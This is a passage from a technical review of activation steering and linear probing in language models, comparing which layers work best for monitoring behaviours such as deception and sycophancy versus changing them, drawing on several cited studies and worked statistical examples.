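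If the activations with and without a behaviour barely differ at some layer, their difference of means will be mostly noise, and adding it there will do little to change the behaviour. But a layer where a probe detects the behaviour well may still be a poor place to change it, because later layers may no longer need the information that the probe reads. Suppose a model settles the tone of its reply at layer 15 and a trace of that decision stays in the residual stream to the end. A probe at layer 27 could read the trace perfectly, but changing the trace there would be too late to affect the decision.

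Tests of whether the best layer for monitoring is also the best for steering have given mixed results. *Sweep Less, Steer More* reports that, on multiple-choice questions in three models, steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ recovered 97% and took 15 steered runs instead of 110. These figures probably overstate how well ordinary probes would identify good steering layers, since d′ measures separation along the steering vector itself. In Billa's experiments, a trained probe's accuracy predicted poorly where steering worked.

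The same method can find that the best layers for probing and steering are far apart in one case and close together in another. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce speech-recognition errors for groups of speakers that the models transcribe badly. In Whisper, the correlation across layers between probe accuracy for the speaker's sex and the benefit of steering was 0.004. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23. In HuBERT, the correlation for age was 0.64, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12 respectively. None of the steering settings they retested cut the error rate by as much as one percentage point, so the ranking of layers by steering benefit depends on small differences in both models.

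### Reading and steering emotion in three models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one layer can serve both purposes in three omni-modal models, which process text, audio and images in one residual stream. They trained probes to recognise five emotions at each layer. To steer, they took the difference of means between emotional and neutral examples, removed the two directions in which activations varied most, and added the result, scaled to 12% of the activation's length. A separate classifier then rated the emotion in the model's text.

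| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy. They report that when they steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy on 30 prompts, steering in the right place was about 26 times as strong as steering at the layer with the highest probe accuracy.

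| Layers steered | Rise in the probability of joy | 95% interval | Rise with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The 26-fold gap (0.549 against 0.021) compares the effect of pushing four layers, each at full strength, with the effect of pushing one. The effect of pushing layer 18 alone is 0.152, still about seven times the 0.021 for layer 27, but the interval for layer 18 includes zero and the two intervals overlap widely. Ratios are also unreliable when the denominator is this close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.128, the top of its interval, the 26-fold gap would shrink to about fourfold and the sevenfold gap would almost vanish.

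Their sweep of all 28 layers is better evidence. It used 100 generations for each combination of layer, emotion and strength. Steering at layer 18 raised the probability of joy by 0.194, while steering at layers 25 to 27 had almost no effect. Layer 27 is therefore a poor place to steer this model. But it is also the last layer (numbering starts at zero), so no later layer can act on a change made there. Few developers would steer at the last layer to change the tone of a whole reply, even if probes performed best there.

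Wang and colleagues found Qwen's best reading layer by training probes on audio or images and testing them on text. A monitor for text would normally be trained on text, and its best layer could be different. Although reading text with a probe trained on audio or images is harder, the probe still reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. A developer who used layer 20 for both purposes would therefore lose about 5% of the probe's peak accuracy, even though the best layers for reading and steering are seven layers apart.

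The distance between peaks means very little when one curve is nearly flat, because that curve's highest point can lie anywhere along the flat part. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart as a sign of a mismatch. All three models met only the peak criterion. Their correlations were all positive, so layers that were better for reading tended to be somewhat better for steering.

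Wang and colleagues recommend steering at a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.75, because steering worked best between 0.48 and 0.74 in all three models. Three depths picked at random would fall within a span that narrow about one time in six. The recommendation also failed in one of the three models. Steering MiniCPM at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122, while steering Phi-4 at the equivalent layers raised it by 0.415. If single-layer steering in MiniCPM was equally weak, its peak at layer 19 may be noise, and only two models support the recommended range. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that the best layers for changing a model's output language varied with the model, its size and the pair of languages. The recommended range is a reasonable place to start a sweep of layers, but the sweep is still necessary.

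### Readability times remaining layers

Wang and colleagues also propose a formula for where steering should work. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the steering effect peaked at around layer 19, the probe came close to its best at layer 20, and the emotion word entered the logit lens's top 50 tokens at layer 23. They infer that steering works best once the model has formed a representation but before it has committed to a word. The formula multiplies how readable the property is by how many layers remain:

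steer(l) ∝ max(0, R(l) − θ) × max(0, L_max − l − τ)

R(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l, and L_max is the number of the last layer. The constant θ is the minimum accuracy, and τ is the minimum number of remaining layers that steering needs.

Here is an invented example for a model whose last layer is 27, with τ = 0:

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Layers remaining | Prediction with θ = 0.5 | Prediction with θ = 0.6 |
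|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 17 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 11 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 7 | 2.10 | 1.40 |
| 24 | 0.85 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted peak comes before the reading peak, as it did in Qwen and Phi-4, but it moves from layer 16 to layer 20 when θ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model to match the measured steering peak. Because they could adjust two constants to match one number, it isn't surprising that the formula predicted layer 20 exactly in Qwen and missed by one layer in Phi-4. A real test would set the constants using some models and then use the same values to predict the peak in another.

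In MiniCPM, the formula predicted that steering would work best at layer 10, but the measured peak was at layer 19. The formula multiplies a factor that increases with probe accuracy, which was highest at layer 10, by one that shrinks with depth. The product can't peak after layer 10, whatever constants are chosen. More generally, the formula can never place the best steering layer after the best reading layer.

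Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula is missing a third factor, a minimum depth that differs between models and below which steering has no effect. That could explain the MiniCPM result, but a developer would need a way to measure this depth without steering, and nobody has proposed one. The formula is still a useful reminder that both of its existing factors matter. Steering is unlikely to work at a layer where the probe fails or, for behaviour that takes many tokens to express, at a layer very close to the output.

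### Changing a judgement or changing an answer

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) swept the layers of Llama 3.1 8B separately for reading and steering. They chose each reading layer by the cross-validated AUROC of a difference-of-means probe. For steering, they chose the block of five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect when steered one at a time.

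| Behaviour | Reading layer | AUROC in cross-validation | Steering block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

The reading layer lies inside the steering block for deception, but nine or ten layers after the end of the block for the other two behaviours. Whether this is strong evidence against a shared layer depends on what Bajwa and Poesio counted as a steering effect.

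They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, asked whether the behaviour was present, and measured the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then steered the model while it read the transcript and measured the gap again. The effect is the share of the distance to a transcript with the behaviour:

effect = (gap_steered − gap_without) / (gap_with − gap_without)

Suppose the gap is −0.8 for honest transcripts and 0.6 for deceptive ones. If steering moves the honest transcripts to −0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. The vector has moved the model halfway towards classifying honest transcripts as deceptive, but the model hasn't written anything deceptive in this test.

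Bajwa and Poesio then steered the chosen blocks while the model wrote its own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24 answers per setting for the behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives their results for difference-of-means vectors with a strength of twice the average difference between the groups.

| Test | Effect on the model's judgement | Behaviour score without steering | Behaviour score with steering |
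|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.05 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.35 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| High stakes, same source as training | 1.57 | 4.08 | 7.54 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Sycophancy, same source as training | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Sycophancy, mathematics | 0.40 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In the real conversations, steering moved the model's judgement by more than the full distance between low and high stakes, but its answers barely changed. For sycophancy, steering at half this strength raised the behaviour score to 9.71 and 9.42 on the two tests but moved the model's judgement in the wrong direction. Coherence fell from above 8 to 2.88 and 4.17, so many of those answers may have been broken text. Adding a full-strength vector at each of five layers was probably too much.

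The judgement test may also favour early layers. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript's tokens, and read the verdict at the last token of the question that followed. Attention has to carry the altered information from the transcript to that last token, and steering the transcript's tokens after the layers where this happens is too late to change the verdict. When a model writes an answer under steering, the vector acts on every token, including the newest, so steering at later layers can still work.

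Raj's two-choice sweep of the same model supports this explanation. The best layers for steering sycophancy and the other behaviours were 12 to 16, only three to seven layers before the reading layer for sycophancy. The two studies also used different prompts and datasets, so the steering measure may not explain the whole shift.

Other researchers have also found effects in early layers. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), copying activations from clean prompts into runs on altered prompts helped most in about the first eight layers of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, but the signal that a run would fail became clear only in late layers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that changing how Llama 3 8B represents numbers with different digit counts altered the model's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 and by 0.018 at layer 16, and moved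 it in the opposite direction at layer 8. Yet the distinction between digit counts was clearest in the middle and later layers. Both interventions altered how the model takes in its input, which may happen earlier than the choices that shape its behaviour.

### A mismatch of directions

A vector that works well for monitoring at one layer may steer badly there because either the layer or the vector is unsuitable for steering. These two causes are easy to confuse, since developers often reuse a probe's weights as a steering vector. The vector was probably part of the problem for Bigelow and colleagues, whose single-layer steering worked with a difference-of-means vector but not with probe weights.

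The best direction for a probe depends partly on how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and that the groups with and without a behaviour differ by (3, 1) on average. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 0.25. If both are independent and normally distributed, a probe along the difference of means has an AUROC of only 0.78, because the first number varies so much. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the direction (0.33, 4), which relies mostly on the less variable second number and has an AUROC of 0.94.

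For steering, the noise matters less than where the vector moves the activation. If only movement along (3, 1) changes the behaviour, a vector along (0.33, 4) has 39% of the effect of a difference-of-means vector of the same length. This is because it lies mostly along the second coordinate, which separates the groups well even though their means differ more along the first.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used a family of directions that runs from the best discriminating direction to the difference of means:

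w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the direction is almost that of Δμ. A smaller λ corrects more strongly for variation within the groups. Sadeghi and Becker tested each direction as both a probe and a steering vector. They set the steering strength so that every direction at a given layer produced the same KL divergence on unrelated text.

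At the main layer, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the difference of means' steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well. The comparison was repeated at ten depths, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the range of directions that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the range that detected the concept best, though the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59.

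Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for two of their three behaviours, deception and high stakes. Logistic regression probes were the best at detecting them on out-of-distribution data, and difference-of-means vectors were the best at changing the model's judgement. For sycophancy, a difference of means taken at the last token was the best detector, and the weights of an attention probe were the best for steering. The training replies differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference, while the attention probe could learn to focus on that word. The choice of tokens can therefore matter as much as the choice between logistic regression and a difference of means.

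If the best directions for reading and steering differ, a developer can store a separate vector for each at the same layer, so this is no reason to use different layers. To find out whether reading and steering work best at different layers, the developer should compare results across layers, using each layer's best reading direction for reading and its best steering direction for steering.

### What a shared layer costs

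In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep over ten depths, the AUROC for any one model and concept varied by no more than 0.04 from three-eighths of the way through the network onwards. The steering effect varied far more. In Llama, the effect on truthfulness fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.117 at layer 18 and 0.041 at layer 24, while the AUROC at those layers was 0.946, 0.952 and 0.939.

The measurements show how much is lost in monitoring and in changing behaviour when both use the same layer. The last column of the table gives a compromise layer for each case, chosen to keep both losses small.

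| Concept and model | Best reading layer | Best steering layer | Steering effect kept at the best reading layer | AUROC lost at the best steering layer | Compromise layer (AUROC lost, steering effect kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 14 | 10 | 73% | 0.014 | 12 (0.002, 94%) |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 16 | 14 | 94% | 0.005 | 14 (0.005, 100%) |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 24 | 21 | 68% | 0.003 | 21 (0.003, 100%) |
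| Sentiment, Llama | 14 | 28 | 75% | 0.016 | 16 (0.003, 98%) |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 18 | 28 | 77% | 0.012 | 24 (0.010, 93%) |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 21 | 24 | 76% | 0.001 | 24 (0.001, 100%) |

In each of the six cases, a single layer comes within 0.010 AUROC of the best probe and keeps at least 93% of the best steering effect. The peaks for sentiment in Llama are 14 layers apart, further than in any of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, but using layer 16 for both purposes would sacrifice almost no probe performance or steering effect. When only one of the two sweeps is feasible, the results in the table support choosing the intervention sweep, because reading at the best steering layer lowered AUROC by at most 0.016, while steering at the best reading layer lost up to a third of the effect.

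Steering also worked best at a later layer than reading in all three sentiment cases, which cannot happen under the formula for readability and remaining layers. Sadeghi and Becker measured sentiment by how likely the next token was to be a positive word rather than a negative one, and late layers often work well for single-token outputs.

These results probably make sharing a layer look slightly easier than it is. The compromise layers were chosen using the same data that was used to measure their losses, so selection error makes those losses look smaller. Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength at each layer to a fixed share of the activation's length, so the amount of side effects could differ between layers. They also measured changes in the probabilities of fixed answers and words, which may not carry over to free-form text. Truthfulness and sentiment are also easier to label than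 deception by an agent.

A small loss of AUROC can also hide a larger loss of recall. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, recall at a false-alarm rate f is

recall = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.980 gives a recall of 72% and an AUROC of 0.964 gives 59%. The loss of 0.016 for sentiment in Llama would mean missing 13 more cases in every hundred. A loss of 0.003 would cost about 3.

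When a probe is about equally accurate at every layer, monitoring can use whichever layer works best for intervention, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show which layer that is. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was almost perfect at every layer of two multimodal models. In Chameleon-7B, changing a single direction at layer 5 had a strong and specific effect of 33 percentage points. In BAGEL, the same kind of intervention had no reliable effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes another property that probes could read but steering could not control, related to how earlier outcomes affect a model's choices. In such cases, there may be no layer that serves both purposes.

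### The same question in model editing

Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights faced a similar problem earlier. A method called causal tracing locates a fact by adding noise to the subject of a prompt, such as the name of a city, and then restoring the original activations a few layers at a time. The model carries the fact in the layers that bring back the right answer. The editing method ROME rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, which its inventors chose using tracing results.

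Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing located each fact. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the success of the editing method ROME, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

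The researchers then tried several versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing. The best match was fact forcing, in which the edited model has to give the right answer even when noise is added to the subject, as it is in tracing. For this task, the tracing result explained an extra 3% of the variation in editing success. The relationship is real but far too weak to guide the choice of layer.

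Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Consistent with this, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer being a bad place to edit. The result shows that tracing is unnecessary for choosing a layer when almost any layer works. It is weaker evidence about steering, where the effect often varies several-fold between layers.

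Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that whether location matters can depend on the type of intervention. They intervened on Alpaca-7B's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. With simple difference-of-means vectors, the 16 heads where probes best detected truthfulness worked much better than 16 random heads. When they trained the interventions instead, random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model, although none of the five had high probe accuracy.

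A trained intervention may therefore make it easier to use one layer for both purposes, since training can make up for a poor location. But location could still affect how long an edit lasts and how much else it changes. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that edits are more robust when they target the components that look up a fact than when they target those that pass it to the output. Causal tracing tends to identify the second kind. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), fine-tuning only layers 24 to 31 of a Qwen model, with 3.3 million trainable parameters, corrected an AI agent's mistakes almost as well as fine-tuning with 15 million, and did less damage to behaviour that was already right. Results in other models were mixed.

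### Making the decision

Using one layer for both purposes saves very little computation, because linear probes take so little to run. It mostly saves development work, since the developer has only one set of activations to store and one layer to retest after the model changes. Some interventions also require a shared layer, because adding only what is missing from a target value involves measuring the activation at the layer being changed.

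The main danger is that steering directly changes the probe's score. Reading the activations just before steering is applied avoids this for the current token, but attention still brings in information from earlier steered tokens. Using separate layers helps only if the probe reads from a layer before the steered one.

The decision starts with two curves on the same set of layers: R(l), the probe's recall at the false-alarm rate the deployment allows, and S(l), the steering effect on behaviour at a strength that keeps side effects acceptable. Each layer should have its own reading direction and its own steering direction. The losses from sharing layer l are

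reading loss = R_best − R(l)

steering loss = 1 − S(l) / S_best

The developer sets a limit for each loss before looking at the curves, for example 2 percentage points of recall and 10% of the steering effect. Resampling the test examples then gives an interval for each loss. A layer qualifies if the whole interval for each loss lies below its limit. Having error bars that overlap with those of the best layer isn't enough, because with a small test set every layer's will. If no layer qualifies, the developer can collect more data or use separate layers.

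Deception in Llama 3.1 8B looks like a good case for using one layer for both monitoring and steering. In Bajwa and Poesio's cross-validation, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, a range that includes the whole steering block (layers 11 to 15). Layer 13 is the obvious candidate because its AUROC was 1.000 and it is in the middle of the steering block.

But those scores are too close to perfect to distinguish between the layers. On Roleplaying, where characters with a motive to lie give honest or deceptive answers, the best probe's AUROC was only 0.706, and it detected 7.8% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The reading curve should come from data like these. The steering curve also needs more work, because steering the block hardly changed how deceptive the model's answers were. Layer 13 is a sensible first layer to test for both purposes, but there is no working intervention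 yet.

For high-stakes situations, the reading layer is 20 and the steering block is layers 6–10. Bajwa and Poesio plot the AUROC at the earlier layers but don't list the values. Sadeghi and Becker's results for the same model give a rough idea of how much would be lost by reading there. At layer 8, their probes for truthfulness, sentiment and unknown answers were 0.023 to 0.033 below their best. If the high-stakes probe lost 0.03, its AUROC would fall from 0.949 to 0.919. Under the normal approximation, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate would drop from 49% to 36%. A service with 1,000 high-stakes requests a day would miss about 130 more of them, which is too many to justify using one layer to simplify the code.

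Based on these figures, the developer should keep the layers separate, although an alarm from layer 20 would then come too late to change layers 6 to 10 for the same token. The intervention sweep is worth repeating with answers that the model writes itself before the developer accepts that problem. If the best layers are then 12 to 16, as they were for other behaviours in Raj's sweep, layer 16 could serve both purposes, since Sadeghi and Becker's three probes lost at most 0.003 there.

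## Checking how far a choice carries over to other tasks, inputs and models

Someone who starts with layers 12 to 16 for high-stakes situations because they worked best for Raj's seven behaviours is assuming that a layer chosen for one task suits another. Developers make a similar assumption about inputs when they steer every prompt at the same layer, and about models when they copy a layer from a paper on a different network. The assumption is weakest for models. For inputs, a simple control accounts for much of the apparent variation in the best layer. For tasks, how well the assumption holds depends a lot on what counts as success.

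### One word or a whole answer

A vector added after the last layer acts directly on the logits. If we ignore the final rescaling step, it changes them by the same amounts at every token, whatever the text is about. That can work for a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", where one fixed word counts as success, but it works badly for refusal. Suppose the vector raises the logit of "Sorry" by 3 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Wherever in the answer "Sorry" had a probability of 1%, it now has 17%, even halfway through a sentence. A refusal uses the word once, at the start, and then different words to explain it. A vector added in the middle of the network can produce that, because the later layers combine it with the context at each token.

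This would explain Billa's finding that one-word answers were easiest to steer near the output. It also fits Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, where success for sentiment peaked in late layers and any positive next word counted as success.

A short answer isn't enough to make late layers work, though. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered two models with 8 billion parameters on questions about character traits. The answers were just "Yes" or "No", yet the effective layers clustered in the middle. "Yes" matched the trait in half of the questions and "No" in the other half, so a vector that only promoted "Yes" would help on one half and hurt on the other. To work on both, steering probably has to act before the model converts information about the trait into a specific word. Answer length therefore seems to matter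 less than whether the same words would count as success on every prompt.

Steering at late layers can also seem to have little effect because of which tokens the researchers steered. In *Line of Sight* (2025), steering a vision-language model through the tokens that represent an image worked better at earlier layers. Setting all the image tokens to zero in the early layers ruined the model's output, but doing so after layer 12 made almost no difference. By then, the information the model needed had apparently moved to other tokens. Changing the image tokens at layer 20 would therefore have little effect, but changing the token the model is currently writing could still work there. This may also be why Bajwa and Poesio found early steering layers when they steered only a transcript.

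These differences explain most of the disagreement about late layers. Wang and colleagues, who found that steering had almost no effect in the last three layers of a 28-layer model, were trying to change the emotional tone of a whole reply, whereas Billa was trying to produce one particular token. Sweeps that use the same vector length at every layer add to the confusion because they steer late layers more weakly in relative terms. Fewer researchers argue for steering at early layers. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), next-token probabilities changed more erratically with steering strength at an early layer than at a middle or late one.

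### Does complexity decide the depth?

Another explanation is that simple properties form early in the network and complex ones later, so each behaviour has a natural depth. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proposes a version of this, in which tasks differ because their concepts become separable at different depths. The table gives the paper's best layer for each task and the share of inputs that steering at that layer moved the wrong way.

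| Task | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

These results don't support the idea that each task has a best depth that holds across models. The best layer for refusal is the earliest of any task in Llama and Mistral but nearly the latest in Qwen, and toxicity shows the reverse. The task accounts for 17% of the variation in the twelve layer numbers, less than the 27% expected on average if the numbers were shuffled at random. In six of the twelve cases, steering at the best layer still moved at least half of the inputs the wrong way, so some of these layers may have ranked best by chance.

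Other results also count against complexity as an explanation. Raj's behaviours ranged from refusal to hallucination and corrigibility, but within any one model their best layers were no more than five layers apart. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers logical reasoning at layers 18 to 22 of Qwen2.5 7B. These overlap with layers 17 to 19, which Raj found for behaviours such as sycophancy in the same model, even though judging whether a syllogism is valid seems more abstract than agreeing with a user. This comparison is only suggestive, because the reasoning layers came from measuring how well activations separate, without a steering sweep. One-word facts, which seem the simplest case, worked best at the end of the network.

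*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) found middle layers the most reliable for changing cognitive style, but it compared only three layers in each model (5, 17 and 25 in Qwen, and 5, 15 and 28 in Phi). That can rule out the ends of the network, but it is too coarse to show whether a layer 40% of the way through works better than one at 60%.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a property's complexity by varying it while keeping the model, the answer format and the steered tokens the same. Until a study does, the answer format and the choice of tokens are better guides to which layers to steer for a new behaviour than a guess about its complexity.

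### Does each input need its own layer?

Even for one behaviour in one model, the best layer may differ between inputs. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) begin by proving that this can happen, using a tiny network with four possible inputs. Between its first two layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. For some inputs this erases part of a vector's effect at layer 1, and for others the effect passes through. Higher scores in the table mean more of the desired behaviour.

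| Input | No steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Any fixed choice of layer helps two of the four inputs and harms the other two. Gadgil and colleagues picked the weights and the scoring rule to produce this result, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

Researchers steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40, on 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions. They measured steerability (the slope of the answer gap against steering strength) for every question at every layer. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. Steering each question at its own best layer would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

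Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best for a new prompt, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the prompt's embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning. They tested this selector with difference-of-means vectors and with vectors that a second small network adapts to each input.

| Vector | Layer | Steerability in Llama | Steerability in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
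| Difference of means | Fixed | 1.259 | 1.493 |
| Difference of means | Predicted for each input | 1.502 | 1.675 |
| Adapted to each input | Fixed | 2.098 | 1.888 |
| Adapted to each input | Predicted for each input | 2.363 | 2.071 |

With difference-of-means vectors, the selector gained 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, far less than the 55% and 86% that seemed possible with a perfect choice of layer. Adapting the vector while keeping the layer fixed gained 67% and 26%. A developer with time to adapt only one of the two to the input would do better to adapt the vector.

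### Why perfect choice looks too good

The figures of 55% and 86% are upper bounds, and noise inflates them. They come from taking the best of 32 or 40 layers for a single question and scoring that choice on the same measurement. We can split the slope for question i at layer l into three parts:

s_il = m_l + d_il + e_il

Here m_l is the layer's average over all questions. The term d_il is a difference that would remain if someone reworded the question. The term e_il depends on incidental details, such as the exact wording or which answer comes first. Choosing the highest slope selects for both d and e, but only d helps on another version of the question.

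Suppose six layers are equally good, and the accidental differences in their measured results are independent with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best of the six will then exceed the average by 1.27 × 0.4 = 0.51 on average. Compared with a fixed-layer steerability of 1.259, that would look like a 40% gain from choosing the right layer, even though no layer is better than the others. The standard deviation is invented, so this example shows only that accidental differences could produce a gain as large as the one Gadgil and colleagues measured. Random error between runs is a much smaller problem. When Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated a similar measurement, only 3.0% of the choices changed.

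One of Gadgil and colleagues' experiments fits this account. They replaced each training question's best layer with whichever of its top two or three layers was most often the best across the dataset. Steering worked better on new questions when the selector was trained on these less exact labels. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer rare labels to learn from about 400 training questions, but it also suggests that a question's exact best layer partly reflects details of that question that do not carry over to others. The fixed layer was already a decent choice, since on average steering each question at its third-best layer beat it, but steering at the fourth-best did not.

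The selector's own gains don't have this bias, because it chose layers for the test questions without seeing their results. It also kept an advantage when the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts. So some of the variation between inputs is predictable, though we can't tell from the gain in steerability what the selector has learned to predict.

The results for longer answers are harder to use. Gadgil and colleagues compared the probabilities of a prepared good response and a prepared bad one, rather than scoring what the model writes. For safety in Llama, the selector raised steerability from −0.045, slightly in the wrong direction, to 0.857. For truthfulness, the difference-of-means averages are identical in Llama and Qwen to three decimal places (0.715 with a fixed layer and 0.830 with the selector), which looks like a copying error.

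On the two-choice questions, the largest average gain was on Qwen3-32B, a newer model, where the selector raised steerability with difference-of-means vectors from 0.229 to 0.985. With the fixed layer, steering moved only 52% of the questions in the right direction. A vector that always favoured the same option would also move about half of them in the right direction if the matching answers were split evenly between the two options. In that case, the selector could have improved the result just by working out which answer each question called for.

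### Predicting the answer explains much of the gain

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this possibility, but with their own selector, W2S-Multi, which outperformed the scoring rules in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. It ranks all the layers for each prompt and steers at the highest-ranked ones. They trained it on 200 questions for each of six traits and tested it on 100 others. They mainly examined questions where the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability below 99%, because the rest had almost no room to improve. To set an upper limit for comparison, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on every test question and used the known answer to pick the best set.

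For each trait, the control used only two fixed sets of three layers, one for questions whose matching answer is "Yes" and one for questions whose matching answer is "No". A simple classifier chose the set by predicting the matching answer from the prompt, and it was wrong in 3.4% of the test evaluations.

The table shows the rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, averaged over the six traits. All methods steered three layers at full strength.

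| How the three layers were chosen | Llama 3 8B | Aya 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator's score | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best single set on the training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by the predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| W2S-Multi, a separate ranking for each input | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for each input, with the answer known | 32.5 | 21.7 |

W2S-Multi, which chooses layers input by input, recovered 93% of the ceiling in Llama and 66% in Aya. The two fixed sets did as well in Llama and clearly better in Aya, so these figures are not strong evidence for choosing layers input by input. The fixed sets closed about two-thirds of the gap between the best single set and the ceiling in Llama, and more than four-fifths of it in Aya. Nelwan and Wicaksono also compared the methods after adding a step that stops steering further layers once the effect levels off. The two fixed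 sets then matched or beat W2S-Multi in 19 of 24 combinations of trait, model and strength rule.

Finding the two sets took 992,000 steered runs per combination, compared with 6,400 for W2S-Multi. When limited to 6,400 runs, the two-set method still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama. So W2S-Multi has some value when the number of steered runs is limited, at least in Llama.

The yes-or-no format probably explains why predicting the answer helps so much. For every Llama trait, the three layers with the largest average effects raised the probability of the matching answer by 10 to 19 points on the "Yes" questions but lowered it on the "No" questions. Avoiding that conflict takes two sets of layers, one for each answer. Eight of the 13 question sets that Gadgil and colleagues used also have only yes-or-no answers, so their selector may have gained in the same way. Nelwan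 and Wicaksono did not run the control on that selector.

They also tested whether the best layers vary among questions with the same matching answer. In all 12 combinations tested, a question's own best layers worked better than layers borrowed from another such question. This is weak evidence of variation, because a question's own layers are by definition the best for it on that measurement, so borrowed ones can at most tie. The last row of the table is a better guide. A perfect choice of layers for each input added 2.4 points over the two fixed sets in Llama and 0.9 points in Aya, and selection error probably inflates even those gains.

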